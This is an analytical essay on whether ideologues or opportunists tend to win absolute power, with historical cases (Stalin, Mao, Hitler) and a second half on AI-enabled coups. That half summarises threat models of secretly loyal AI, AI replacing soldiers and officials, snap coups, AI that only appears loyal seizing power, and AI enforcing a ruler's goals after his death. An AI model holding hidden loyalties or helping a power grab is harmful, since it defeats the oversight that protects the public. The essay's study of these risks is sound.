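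The campaign put Stalin's rule at risk. Peasants staged more than 13,000 protests and riots in 1930. That March, Stalin blamed overzealous local officials and let people leave the collective farms. The share of households in them fell from more than half to less than a quarter by the autumn. He had an excuse to end the campaign, but he resumed it within months. The famine that followed killed at least five million people, and in 1932 a party official circulated a document calling for Stalin's removal.

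Kotkin thinks hardly any other Soviet leader would have carried through collectivization, which suggests that Stalin's own beliefs made the difference. Opportunism could also explain the policy, because collective farms let the state take grain without bargaining and gave it control over the peasants, the largest group outside the party's reach. Stalin had also defended concessions to the peasants while Bukharin was his ally, and turned against those concessions once he no longer needed Bukharin. An ambitious opportunist might have accepted a few dangerous years in return for that much control. But Stalin's decision to resume collectivization after the retreat of 1930 is easier to explain if he believed in it.

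We can learn much less from Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939. An inflexible believer would probably have refused to sign, because communists had spent years calling fascism their worst enemy. An opportunist would have accepted, since Hitler was offering territory from the Baltic to the Danube, in Bullock's words, "in return for doing nothing at all", but so would a flexible communist. That September, Stalin privately told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the international communist organisation, that he had no objection to the capitalist countries fighting and weakening one another. The pact shows only that Stalin was not the most rigid kind of ideologue, and the same is true of Hitler, who broke it as soon as he felt ready.

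Althaus and co-authors count Stalin among the fanatics, citing the Great Purge of 1937–38, in which his secret police tortured people into confessing to imaginary treason and executed hundreds of thousands. Either belief or fear could explain why he set quotas for the arrest of former peasants and shot much of his officer corps with a war approaching. A ruler who only wanted to be safe had little reason to go beyond killing his rivals, but one who saw spies everywhere might kill people who posed no threat to him. Althaus and co-authors also think leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, so in their account a leader can be devoted to a creed and also crave power.

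### Mao and the Cultural Revolution

Jung Chang and Jon Halliday's biography *Mao: The Unknown Story* (2005) portrays Mao as a man who drifted into communism, never believed in it and cared only about his own power. Their evidence includes notes he wrote in the margins of an ethics textbook as a young man, in which he said that people like him had a duty only to themselves.

Many China scholars attacked the book. Andrew Nathan complained that readers could not check many of its sources and that Chang and Halliday chose whatever made Mao look worst. Gregor Benton and Lin Chun later collected critical reviews in *Was Mao Really a Monster?* Chang and Halliday defended their research. Most critics accept that Mao was ruthless and responsible for a terrible famine, so the argument about his motives is narrower than the argument about the book. Mao's notes are weak evidence of his motives because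 he wrote them a few years before he became a communist.

Mao's early career suggests that he was a believer. The Chinese Communist Party had only about 50 members when he attended its founding congress in 1921. An ambitious young man with no beliefs would have done better to serve a warlord or join the much larger Nationalist movement. Mao did work for the Nationalists in the mid-1920s, while the two parties were allies, but after the Nationalists turned on the communists in 1927, he spent years as a hunted guerrilla.

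Mao's response to criticism in 1959 doesn't settle whether he was an ideologue or an opportunist. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a private letter that summer about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and intensified the campaign, and the famine grew worse. An ideologue might have done this because he could not accept that the policy was wrong, but an opportunist might have done it because admitting a disastrous mistake could have led to his removal.

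The Cultural Revolution is a better test. After the famine, Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and Deng Xiaoping took on more of the work of governing and let peasants do some private farming again. Mao thought officials like them were leading China back towards capitalism, as he believed Nikita Khrushchev had done in the Soviet Union. In 1966 he called on students, and later workers, to attack the party's own leaders.

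An opportunist would have wanted Liu out of the way, and Mao demoted him within months. But Mao then encouraged rebels to overthrow party committees across the country in early 1967, and rival factions were soon fighting with army weapons. That July, Mao had to leave Wuhan in a hurry when local soldiers and workers turned on his envoys. He was still tearing apart the organisation through which he ruled, at some danger to himself, long after he had defeated his main rival.

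Mao's attack on the party may still have been opportunistic. Khrushchev had denounced Stalin three years after Stalin's death, and Mao may have feared the same from Liu. The attack also left nobody with enough standing to challenge him. Once the students became a nuisance he dropped them, using the army to restore order in 1968 and sending millions of young people to the countryside. But if he had cared only about his own safety, he would hardly have made the army and its leader, Lin Biao, so powerful. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot to kill Mao.

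Mao's last years suggest that he cared about what would happen after his death. He brought Deng back into government in 1973 because he needed capable administrators, then approved his removal in 1976 when Deng seemed likely to undo the Cultural Revolution. Mao's fear was reasonable, since China did change course after he died. But he had made himself the symbol of his programme, so it is almost impossible to tell whether he was trying to protect the programme or his own reputation.

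### Fixed ends and flexible means

Bullock thought that combining a consistent aim with opportunism about methods was a classic recipe for success in foreign affairs. A leader who does this is a flexible ideologue, as Lee Kuan Yew was. The description fits Hitler best, and Stalin and Mao reasonably well. Mao, for example, allied with the Nationalists against Japan and welcomed President Nixon to Beijing in 1972.

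Bullock contrasts Hitler with Mussolini, an opportunist who snatched at every chance but never combined his successes into a coherent policy. This may help explain why Mussolini did badly in war, but it didn't keep him from winning power. He became prime minister a decade before Hitler became chancellor, and he governed Italy for more than 20 years. His power was less complete than Hitler's, though. In 1943 his own party's Grand Council voted against him, and the king dismissed him and had him arrested.

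Some losers also combined firm aims with flexible methods. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, wanted a united and strong China. He worked with the communists, massacred them, and worked with them again against Japan, but Mao drove him from the mainland in 1949. Trotsky recruited tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers into the Red Army to save a communist revolution, but he lost to Stalin. If historians would call 90% of winners and 80% of losers flexible believers, learning that a contender is one should raise our estimate of his odds of winning by only an eighth (0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125).

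Hindsight makes the description even easier to apply to winners, because we call a leader's change of course tactical if he wins and inconsistent if he loses. A biographer can also make almost any reversal look like a change of means by defining the leader's aim more broadly. Stalin replaced the early Bolshevik hope of imminent world revolution with "socialism in one country", which could count as abandoning an end or as finding a new way to reach it. This objection applies less to Hitler, because he wrote down fairly specific aims in the 1920s and tried to carry them out in the 1940s.

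The clearest signs of conviction in all three men also date from after they had won power. Collectivisation, the murder of the Jews and the Cultural Revolution each began when the ruler already dominated his party or state. All three were much more accommodating while they were rising, so their rise is easier to attribute to flexibility than to belief. To find out whether belief also helped, historians would have to judge the aims and methods of rival contenders from documents written before anyone knew who would win, such as the speeches and letters of the leading Bolsheviks in 1922.

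## Would advanced AI change which type wins?

Hitler, Stalin and Mao all depended on other people. Stalin needed local party secretaries to send the right delegates to congresses, and Mao needed the army to restore order in 1968. Belief and flexibility helped such men largely by influencing the people they depended on. Advanced AI might let a ruler do without most of those people.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out this argument at length. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even one person seizes power by using AI for work that once needed many human supporters. The report concerns AI much more capable than the systems that existed when it came out in April 2025. Such AI would outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could run robots in place of soldiers.

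### Replacing the people every ruler needed

Even a dictator rules through other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or leak information, and workers can strike. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators have needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if obedient AI could perform the state's key functions.

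In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana. So much of society was unhappy with how the officers governed that they eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. If the officers had been able to replace uncooperative people with machines, they would have had less reason to give way.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that would make a coup easier. A government or army could openly adopt AI that obeys its leader. Someone could build AI that appears to serve an institution but is secretly loyal to its builder. Or a few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's. Open obedience would mainly help a head of state, who can claim a right to command the army. The head of an AI company can't claim that right and would have to hide the AI's loyalty. Davidson thinks the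 risk of discovery makes a coup harder for the company head than for the head of state.

A plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else believes it has already won. This kind of coup has never required conviction, which may be one reason the former officers in Thorsen's data were less ideological than other dictators.

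A coup gives its leader control of one country. To rule beyond its borders, he would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or force large enough to dominate all rivals. AI might produce such a lead because it could take over AI research. The first project to automate its own research would progress faster than its rivals, so a lead of a few months could grow very large. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state could use this lead to stop all other AI programmes by force. It also warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system could overthrow the political and military authorities above him.

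Althaus and co-authors doubt that anyone will get so far ahead. Several American companies and China are competing, progress may be gradual enough for rivals to keep up, and nuclear weapons may continue to deter conquest for some time. They cite a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 74% chance of several powers remaining after AI transforms the world. Even if several powers remain, each could have an absolute ruler at home.

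### How much of each type's advantage would survive

Machines that obey their owner will work without believing in a movement's future, so someone who owns enough of them doesn't need a creed to overcome the free-rider problem. Davidson told AXRP that people who grab power today have to offer "plausible ideologies" to rally supporters, and that sufficiently powerful AI would remove that need. An opportunist would no longer have to build a movement of believers, take one over or spend years pretending to share its creed.

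But opportunists would lose advantages too. An opportunist can outbid an ideologue who is saving money for his programme, but this doesn't help if there are no supporters to pay. Being free to change allies also matters less to a leader who needs few of them. A leader with obedient machines wouldn't need the unscrupulous assistants Hayek described, though he would still have to be willing to give the orders himself.

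Outsiders would lose the most. Lenin and Khomeini held no office when they began, and they won partly because soldiers stopped defending the government. An army of machines wouldn't desert out of exhaustion with a war or sympathy for a crowd, so whoever commanded it at the start would have a much better chance of keeping power.

If Thorsen is right that long and dangerous routes to power deter self-seekers, a shorter and safer route through AI would reduce the number of believers among serious contenders. Someone who becomes head of an AI company or wins an election has usually not had to risk prison for a cause. These careers may still attract people with strong beliefs, but they also attract people who want money, fame or office.

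Believers might gain at the last stage, however, when a ruler tries to escape all control. Thorsen found that ideological dictators tended to have less personal power than selfish ones. If that is because their parties held them back, AI would help believers more than self-seekers, who had usually escaped such limits already. A committed communist could take office as head of his party, then use AI to run the country without its central committee. But if believers stop gathering power once they have enough for their programme, as Thorsen thinks, AI would change less.

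All of this assumes that machines have replaced nearly everyone whose help a plotter would need. Before then, a plotter would still need some engineers and officers, and they would have to keep quiet. Davidson points out that a company could hardly tell its whole staff about a planned coup and keep it secret. A small group of believers might keep the secret better than a group working for pay, since a rival could offer the paid group more. Conviction could therefore still help in an early attempt, when AI does only part of the work.

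### The share of winners again

Suppose, as before, that 50 ideologues and 950 opportunists try for supreme office. Let *k* be the number of times likelier each ideologue is to succeed. The earlier formula then becomes

*ideologues' share of winners = (k × N<sub>I</sub>) ÷ (k × N<sub>I</sub> + N<sub>O</sub>)*

If AI cuts the ideologues' advantage from tenfold to twofold, their share of the winners falls from 34% to 9.5% (100 ÷ 1,050). With no advantage, they would be 5% of the winners, the same as their share of the contenders.

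The result depends at least as much on who the contenders are:

| Ideologues among contenders | Ten times likelier to succeed | Twice as likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 25% | 77% | 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

If half of the people with a chance of seizing power through AI were ideologues, they would make up half of the winners even if they were no more likely to succeed than the others. That is a larger share than they had in the original example, where they were ten times as likely to succeed.

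All of these numbers are invented. The real pool of contenders is tiny, perhaps a few dozen people at any time, and they differ from the guerrillas, officers and party organisers who competed for power in the past. If one of them gained a decisive advantage over the whole world, there would be only one winner, and the "share" would be the probability that he was an ideologue. Knowing those few dozen people well would be more useful than any average taken from past dictators.

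### Who is in a position to try

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to plot to seize power. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says the risk is greatest in countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, because their rulers have already taken at least half the steps toward absolute power. If AI mainly helps existing strongmen remove the last limits on their power, opportunists should do well, since such rulers are more often opportunists than ideologues.

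Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two necessary steps, each with a probability of about 40%, for a combined probability of 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a president and a company could each attempt a coup. The estimate shows that he takes the danger seriously, but it is too rough to compare precisely with other risks.

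Few companies build the most advanced AI. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge, according to Forethought. The same three companies make the strongest public models in late 2026. Access can be narrower when a model is dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to its own staff and selected outside organisations. This gave defenders time to repair their systems, but a private company decided which defenders got it.

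A few people often control these companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The company has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this arrangement to the ones Zuckerberg and Musk use.

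Anthropic's trust is a real limit on its founders, though vacancies can weaken it. In October, before the share sale, the trust was entitled to choose four of seven directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has supervoting shares, which carry extra votes. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, notes that Alphabet's founders used similar power to pay for long-term projects that succeeded, while at other companies it protected failing leaders. If a founder with this control wanted to rule a country, shareholders might be unable to remove him, though the control isn't evidence that he wants to.

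A board with the formal right to dismiss a chief executive may also be unable to enforce its decision. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later, after employees threatened to leave and investors put pressure on the company. Most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker sees this as a reason to ask who can really say no to an AI company. The episode also shows how much Altman's position depended on human support. If AI had been doing the employees' work, their threat would have mattered much less, and the outcome might have depended on who controlled the company's computers.

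Outside checks on AI companies are weak so far. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI. Its commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". The following month, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves.

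The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the January date. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines specifically deals with a chief executive who misuses his own company's models. The accord is also a poor safeguard against a president, since his own administration's task force negotiated the dates.

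Powerful people have a selfish reason to want stronger checks, because any of them could lose to someone else's coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar hope that this will lead them to restrain one another. Altman has said he fears that too few people could control AI (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). An ideologue or an opportunist could share that fear, so such statements are weak evidence of which type the speaker is.

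### Would fanatics be readier to try?

Ideologues could still have an advantage if Althaus and co-authors are right that fanatics attempt coups more often than other people and may be better at them. They expect more attempts because fanatics are certain of their vision, despise compromise and want total victory.

AI would weaken some of the fanatics' advantages in carrying out a coup. Group loyalty matters less if one person can act almost alone, and willingness to risk death matters less if machines do the fighting. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that AI might make it possible to seize power mainly by manipulation, with little bloodshed. That would attract people who want power but would never have joined a violent revolution. They also compare fanatics with unusually kind people, who would hardly ever attempt a coup, but the relevant comparison here is with ambitious opportunists.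 They conclude that fanatics and malevolent people, who would include some opportunists, "might only be somewhat more likely to attempt coups".

The ideologues' share of winners depends heavily on how much more likely they are to try. Suppose the 50 ideologues and 950 opportunists are now people able to attempt a coup, whether or not they do, and that an ideologue who tries is twice as likely to succeed as an opportunist who tries. If ideologues are also one and a half times as likely to try, each is three times as likely to win as an opportunist (2 × 1.5), and ideologues make up about 14% of the winners. If they are ten times as likely to try, each is 20 times as likely to win, and their share is 51%.

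The risk of losing control of the AI might deter opportunists more than believers. If the AI only seemed loyal, it could help a plotter take power and then take it from him. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that the head of an AI company, who already has a comfortable life, would hesitate at even a 5% chance of this. Someone who thinks humanity's future depends on his victory might accept that risk more readily. Davidson replied that a company willing to deploy its AI widely has already accepted much of the danger, although he agreed that a plotter would probably have to deploy it faster than he otherwise would.

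Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also think many potential plotters are "opportunistic", meaning they would seize power only if an easy chance came along. An ideologue can be opportunistic in this sense too. But if easy chances tempt self-seekers more than ideologues, good safeguards would raise the ideologues' share of those who still try. Suppose safeguards deter 90% of the 950 self-seeking opportunists but only half of the 50 ideologues, leaving 95 and 25. If each remaining ideologue is twice as likely to succeed as each remaining opportunist, the ideologues' share of winners rises from 9.5% back to 34%.

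That would still be an improvement. If 0.8% of the ideologues and 0.4% of the opportunists who try succeed, the average number of winners falls from 4.2 to about 0.6, and the average number of ideologues among them falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A larger share of the remaining danger would come from determined people, who might also try to dismantle the safeguards.

### Technical foresight

In an online debate about these scenarios, one commenter argued that taking power through AI could require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate people than past seizures of power, but more technical foresight and awareness of the stakes. The commenter therefore doubted that the winner would have worse values than the average person.

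This is more plausible for the head of an AI company than for a president or general, who has already come through a political or military career. Even in a company, technical foresight may not be enough. Altman's return to OpenAI depended on employees and investors taking his side. Similarly, in Anderson's study of ordinary workplaces, building alliances had the strongest link with power. Skill at winning support would matter less only once AI had replaced the people whose support a leader needed.

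Foresight doesn't clearly favour either type. An opportunist may see earlier than others that AI will bring power and position himself to control it. But the party founders in Hanson's account gave up other options when success looked unlikely, and someone who devoted himself to advanced AI when most people thought it was a fantasy somewhat resembles them. Such a person may have strong views about what the technology is for. If the early AI companies attracted many people like this, ideologues could be much more common among the leaders of AI projects than among ordinary politicians. Nobody seems to have measured this, though, and sincerely wanting to build safe or beneficial AI is very different from wanting to rule.

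### A race between states

If states compete for a decisive advantage, the winning state's political system may matter more than any leader's motives. An ideologue who leads a country with working courts, elections and a divided army can't simply impose his creed after the country wins. But if the ruler already faces no effective check, the state's victory gives him absolute power, so which type wins depends on who holds office at the time.

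Strongly ideological states start far behind. Althaus and co-authors count only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together these produce about 0.5% of the world's economic output. A dogmatic government might also handicap itself by making its AI agree with its creed, unless it exempted subjects such as weapons and strategy. The more serious competitors are the United States and China. Althaus and co-authors regard China's government as mostly pragmatic, and guess that 5% to 25% of Communist Party members are true believers. But a believer can lead a party full of careerists, so we can't infer from this estimate whether a Chinese victory would benefit an ideologue or an opportunist.

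Davidson told AXRP that an American lead would probably not lead to complete world domination if power within the United States stayed divided. Some influential groups there are committed to democracy and trade, and competing companies would sell AI abroad at lower prices than a monopoly would. One person with total control could ignore those groups and force the companies to charge foreigners as much as possible.

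*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a strategy in which democracies win the AI race and then press other countries to accept limits on AI. One difficulty with this strategy is that racing could make a coup at home easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that fear of a rival could lead an army to adopt obedient machines before anyone has worked out whom they should obey in a constitutional crisis. A government might also merge the leading AI projects into one to protect secrets, leaving nobody outside with AI good enough to check that project's systems.

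A democratic constitution doesn't prevent this by itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that help authoritarian control did not correspond closely to the type of government. These features included too much reliance on automation, large centralised stores of data and gaps in oversight, and did not depend on especially accurate or advanced AI. If a democracy built such systems to win the race, any future leader who wanted to stay in power could use them too.

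## Whose goals would be easier to correct afterwards?

Anyone who wins absolute power will be wrong about something, perhaps about what matters most. Revisability is how likely a ruler's goals are to change in response to argument, evidence, pressure or succession. The ruler might change his mind, or he might let others argue with him and live differently, so that better ideas can spread without his approval. He might also die or leave office, and a successor might change course. Mao never renounced the Cultural Revolution and punished people who criticised it, but his successors abandoned it soon after his death.

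### Changing his own mind

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) argues that one kind of ideologue, the fanatic, is almost impossible to correct. Fanatics combine certainty with hatred of an enemy and readiness to use any means, and they regard doubt as evil, not just mistaken. When the facts contradict their creed, they may try to change the facts to fit it. Yigal Amir apparently assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995 partly to make the Torah's predictions come true.

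A reader objected that Genghis Khan built his empire through conquest, without much ideology. One co-author replied that a pure conqueror would at least be open, in principle, to reflection, trade and compromise. Genghis Khan is an awkward example for both. He came to believe that Heaven had given him a right to rule the world, and he treated people who denied that right as enemies, but his empire tolerated many religions.

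An opportunist's openness to reflection in principle may not make him much easier to correct. He has no creed that forbids him to ask what is good, but he has no reason to ask either. If he wants only his own power and comfort, learning that his policies are unjust gives him no motive to change them. An ideologue at least cares about something beyond himself, and his creed usually includes factual claims that could prove false. A communist who wants collective farms because he thinks they will feed people has a reason to give them up if they produce famine, while a ruler who wants them because they help him control the peasants does not.

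Mikhail Gorbachev, whom many historians regard as a sincere socialist, became Soviet leader in 1985. He came to think the system was failing, and in 1989 he let voters choose between candidates for a new parliament. Two years later he had lost power and the country had broken up. Mobutu legalised rival parties in 1990, as the end of the Cold War was reducing his Western support, but he divided and outmanoeuvred them and stayed in power until 1997. Mobutu was responding to pressure, and nobody can put pressure on an absolute ruler. The flexibility that helps an opportunist to rise may therefore disappear once he has won.

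Few dictators of either type seem to change their minds. In Thorsen's obituary data, roughly 12 of 297 rulers (4%) switched ideologies. Even if all 12 came from the 69% whom she scored as relatively or very ideological, only about 6% of that group would have switched. The obituaries probably missed some changes, but they would have to have missed many before anyone could count on a ruler changing his mind.

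Ordinary people are not always much more willing than fanatics to change their minds. Althaus and co-authors cite research in which about a fifth of people in Western societies tended to disagree that their beliefs should follow the evidence, so an opportunist who isn't a fanatic may still refuse to admit a mistake.

### Letting other people argue

Fanatics tend to condemn a wide range of behaviour. In the early 1990s, a strict Islamic study group in Saudi Arabia, some of whose members later joined al-Qaeda, banned *The Smurfs*. According to a former member, the group thought the cartoon was a Western plot to promote witchcraft and sexual freedom. A ruler with views like these would leave people little room to try other ways of living and find out that they work.

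An opportunist may not care what people watch or believe as long as they don't threaten him, but there are exceptions. Mobutu banned Western suits and Christian names in the 1970s as part of a nationalist campaign that built up his authority. More importantly, freedom in private life does little to correct a government. People have to criticise the ruler in public and organise against him, and an opportunist has every reason to stop them.

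Pragmatists can stop other people from correcting their goals. Lee Kuan Yew was far more practical than a fanatic, but he jailed opponents without trial. Ideologues often stop correction too, except for those whose creed requires them to let other people overrule them. Alejandro Lanusse, for example, let Argentina hold an election in 1973, and the Peronists won, though the army had mostly kept them out of power for 18 years. Ideologues therefore include both the rulers most willing to accept correction and those least willing. But a ruler like Lanusse is unlikely to seek absolute power.

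### Deaths since 1800

To show how dangerous fanatics are, Althaus and co-authors counted deaths from mass violence since 1800. They found 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. They then classified the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which account for 95% of that total, by regime type and motive. In these larger events, fanatical actors were responsible for 69% of deaths (174 million) and non-fanatical actors for 16% (40 million), with about 15% in neither group.

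They left out deaths they considered unintended, including about 30 million in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in the famines of British India. They included the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s because they think Stalin deliberately made it worse. Adding the Great Leap Forward to the fanatics' total and the Indian famines to the non-fanatics' would only reduce the fanatics' share from 69% to about 66%.

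The starting date may matter more, because it excludes the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic and Arab slave trades. Each of these killed more than 15 million people, and greed was a major motive. The ten worst events also account for 68% of all the deaths, so the result depends on a few regimes and is weak evidence about the typical fanatic. The co-authors, who say they are not historians, also had to make many judgement calls about motive.

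In *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, Eswaran (2021) used data from 1800 to 2020 and found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. His model starts with a desire for territory and adds hostility between "us" and "them", so the same killer can be motivated by both conquest and belief.

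All of these figures measure harm, not how easily a ruler's goals could be corrected. Althaus and co-authors focus on intentional deaths because these reveal what a ruler wants for its own sake, but a regime can pursue a terrible goal briefly or a less deadly one for generations. Pol Pot's regime killed around a fifth of Cambodia's eight million people and lasted less than four years. North Korea's has caused far fewer deaths, a few hundred thousand in recent decades, but the same family has ruled since 1948.

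North Korea is also hard to classify as either type. Althaus and co-authors consider its government fanatical, but Thorsen scored both Kim Il-sung and his son Kim Jong-il as self-interested. If she is right, self-interested leaders have run one of the least correctable governments.

### Wanting a little or wanting everything

In a rich future, a ruler who wants palaces, safety and good doctors could have them all and leave almost everything else to other people. Althaus and co-authors suggest that most selfish people would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas someone with a moral plan for the universe may regard every unused galaxy as a waste.

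Tom Davidson writes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that ruthless people often mistreat others because they gain something by it, and that a secure ruler with highly advanced technology would have less to gain. But he also expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and callous, and security wouldn't remove a desire for cruelty or revenge.

Some opportunists have desires that are hard to satisfy. Thorsen's ruler who values power for itself never has enough of it, and a man who wants to outrank everybody needs everybody else to stay below him. A 2026 Forethought podcast discussed whether selfish desires would run out in a world with very advanced AI. Some sincere creeds, by contrast, require little of others. The Amish don't need the rest of the country to join them. Respect for human rights mainly requires people not to kill or torture one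 another, which is compatible with many different societies.

A small model with invented numbers helps separate ambition from hostility. Suppose two rulers can either split 100 units of resources equally or fight for all of them with even odds. Fighting destroys 10 units, so the winner gets 90 and the loser gets nothing.

| What the ruler wants | Value of the deal | Average value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
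| Only 1 unit | 1 | 0.5 |
| As much as possible | 50 | 45 |
| As much as possible, but each unit his rival holds counts as a loss of 2 | −50 | −45 |

The easily satisfied ruler and the ruler with boundless ambition both prefer the deal. Only the third prefers to fight. If he counts each unit his rival holds as a loss of *h*, the deal is worth 50 − 50*h* to him and fighting is worth 45 − 45*h*, so he fights whenever *h* is greater than 1. A ruler with limitless goals can therefore still accept a bargain, unless he cares more about what his enemy has than about what he has himself. A fanatic may feel this way about heretics, but a vain opportunist may feel the same about anyone who rivals him.

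A survey by Althaus and co-authors in six countries also suggests that this kind of hostility isn't confined to fanatics. Support for creating a hell to punish the wicked correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several signs of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These figures are rough because the questions were strange, many people answered them inconsistently, and only 1,084 of the 3,082 participants met the conditions for inclusion.

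Bargaining also requires another party with something to offer. A man who ruled the whole world would have nobody to bargain with, and other people's freedom would depend on how much he wanted for himself.

### Leaving office

A ruler who leaves voluntarily gives his successor a chance to change course. Thorsen found that only 7% of the dictators she studied left completely voluntarily. Another 22% left somewhat voluntarily, for example by accepting an election defeat when they might have stayed in power by force.

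The rulers who left voluntarily were mainly strong ideologues, such as Lee and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, and officers who held elections without standing in them. But across the dataset, ideological rulers were only slightly more likely to leave voluntarily. The correlation between leaving voluntarily and Thorsen's overall judgement of a ruler's motives was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. When she used direct statements from the obituaries, it was 0.11, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. In her case studies, she treated stepping down as a sign of belief, and the same reasoning may have raised some of her scores in the dataset.

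Former guerrillas and men who had inherited power were the least likely to leave voluntarily. The guerrillas had risked the most for their cause and tended to be more ideological than other dictators. Thorsen thinks their convictions may have stopped them from seeing the damage they were doing. Pol Pot is an extreme case. After losing power, he kept fighting from the jungle for more than a decade and taught students how to carry out a revolution, stopping only when his followers had deserted him.

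A king or a dictator's son may never have held strong beliefs, but he still has a reason to stay in power, because his family's wealth and safety depend on it. Opportunists can therefore keep outsiders from succeeding them as effectively as guerrillas can, by handing the country to their children.

Nyerere shows how hard these cases are to classify. Thorsen lists him among the dictators who left office voluntarily, but also cites him as a believer who was slow to see the harm his ideas were doing. Both descriptions are partly true. His socialist farming policies had badly damaged Tanzania's economy by the time he gave up the presidency in 1985. His successor, Ali Hassan Mwinyi, began to free prices and trade while Nyerere was still chairman of the ruling party.

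A leader can also step down to preserve his programme. Lee, who chose his successor and stayed on as an adviser, wanted Singapore to keep to the same course after he left. The goals of an officer who gives up power after an election are much easier to revise, because he doesn't choose his successor.

### China after Mao

Mao died in September 1976 at 82. Within a month his successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested the leading radicals of the Cultural Revolution, including Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. But Hua's authority came from Mao, and the leadership promised in a February 1977 editorial to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from power, returned that summer. By the end of 1978 he and his allies had turned the party towards economic growth.

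Part of the correction came from peasants. In late 1978, 18 households in Xiaogang village secretly divided up their collective's land and agreed to farm it separately. Their harvest rose sharply, and provincial officials let them continue. Within about five years, nearly all of China's peasants were farming as households. Mao had stopped similar experiments in the early 1960s, so the evidence that they worked had been available for years, but by the late 1970s different people were in a position to act on it.

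China's new leaders could not have done this if Mao had destroyed everyone who disagreed with him. Liu Shaoqi, his main target, died in custody in 1969, but Deng survived, as did many other officials whom Mao had purged. They knew how to run the country and had personal reasons to dislike the Cultural Revolution. Mao had also failed to arrange a lasting succession. Lin Biao, his chosen heir, was already dead, and Hua was too weak to protect Mao's programme.

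The Chinese Communist Party corrected only some of what Mao had done. In 1981 it officially blamed him for the Cultural Revolution but ruled that his achievements outweighed his mistakes. It gave up much of his economic policy but kept its monopoly on power. Deng had the dissident Wei Jingsheng jailed in 1979 and sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989. A successor will usually correct the policies that hurt him and his allies, but he may keep others that hurt everyone else.

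If Mao had lived to 100, he might have ruled until 1993. He could still have stopped Deng, as he did in 1976, and little in his last years suggests that he would have changed his mind.

### If succession stopped

Lock-in means that the ruling goals or institutions can no longer be changed. The death of rulers has been one of the main obstacles to it. Althaus and co-authors point out that internal protest did not bring down the most totalitarian regimes of the last century. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed Hitler and Pol Pot.

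Advanced AI might weaken both of these checks. Medical progress could extend a ruler's life indefinitely, or engineers might one day run a detailed copy of his brain on a computer. Even if he died, AI systems could keep enforcing his instructions and refuse to obey anyone who tried to change them. A ruler who had taken power with obedient AI, as Forethought describes, would already control such systems. New weapons might also make invasion too dangerous. North Korea's nuclear weapons already help deter much stronger countries, although its economy produces only about $30 billion a year.

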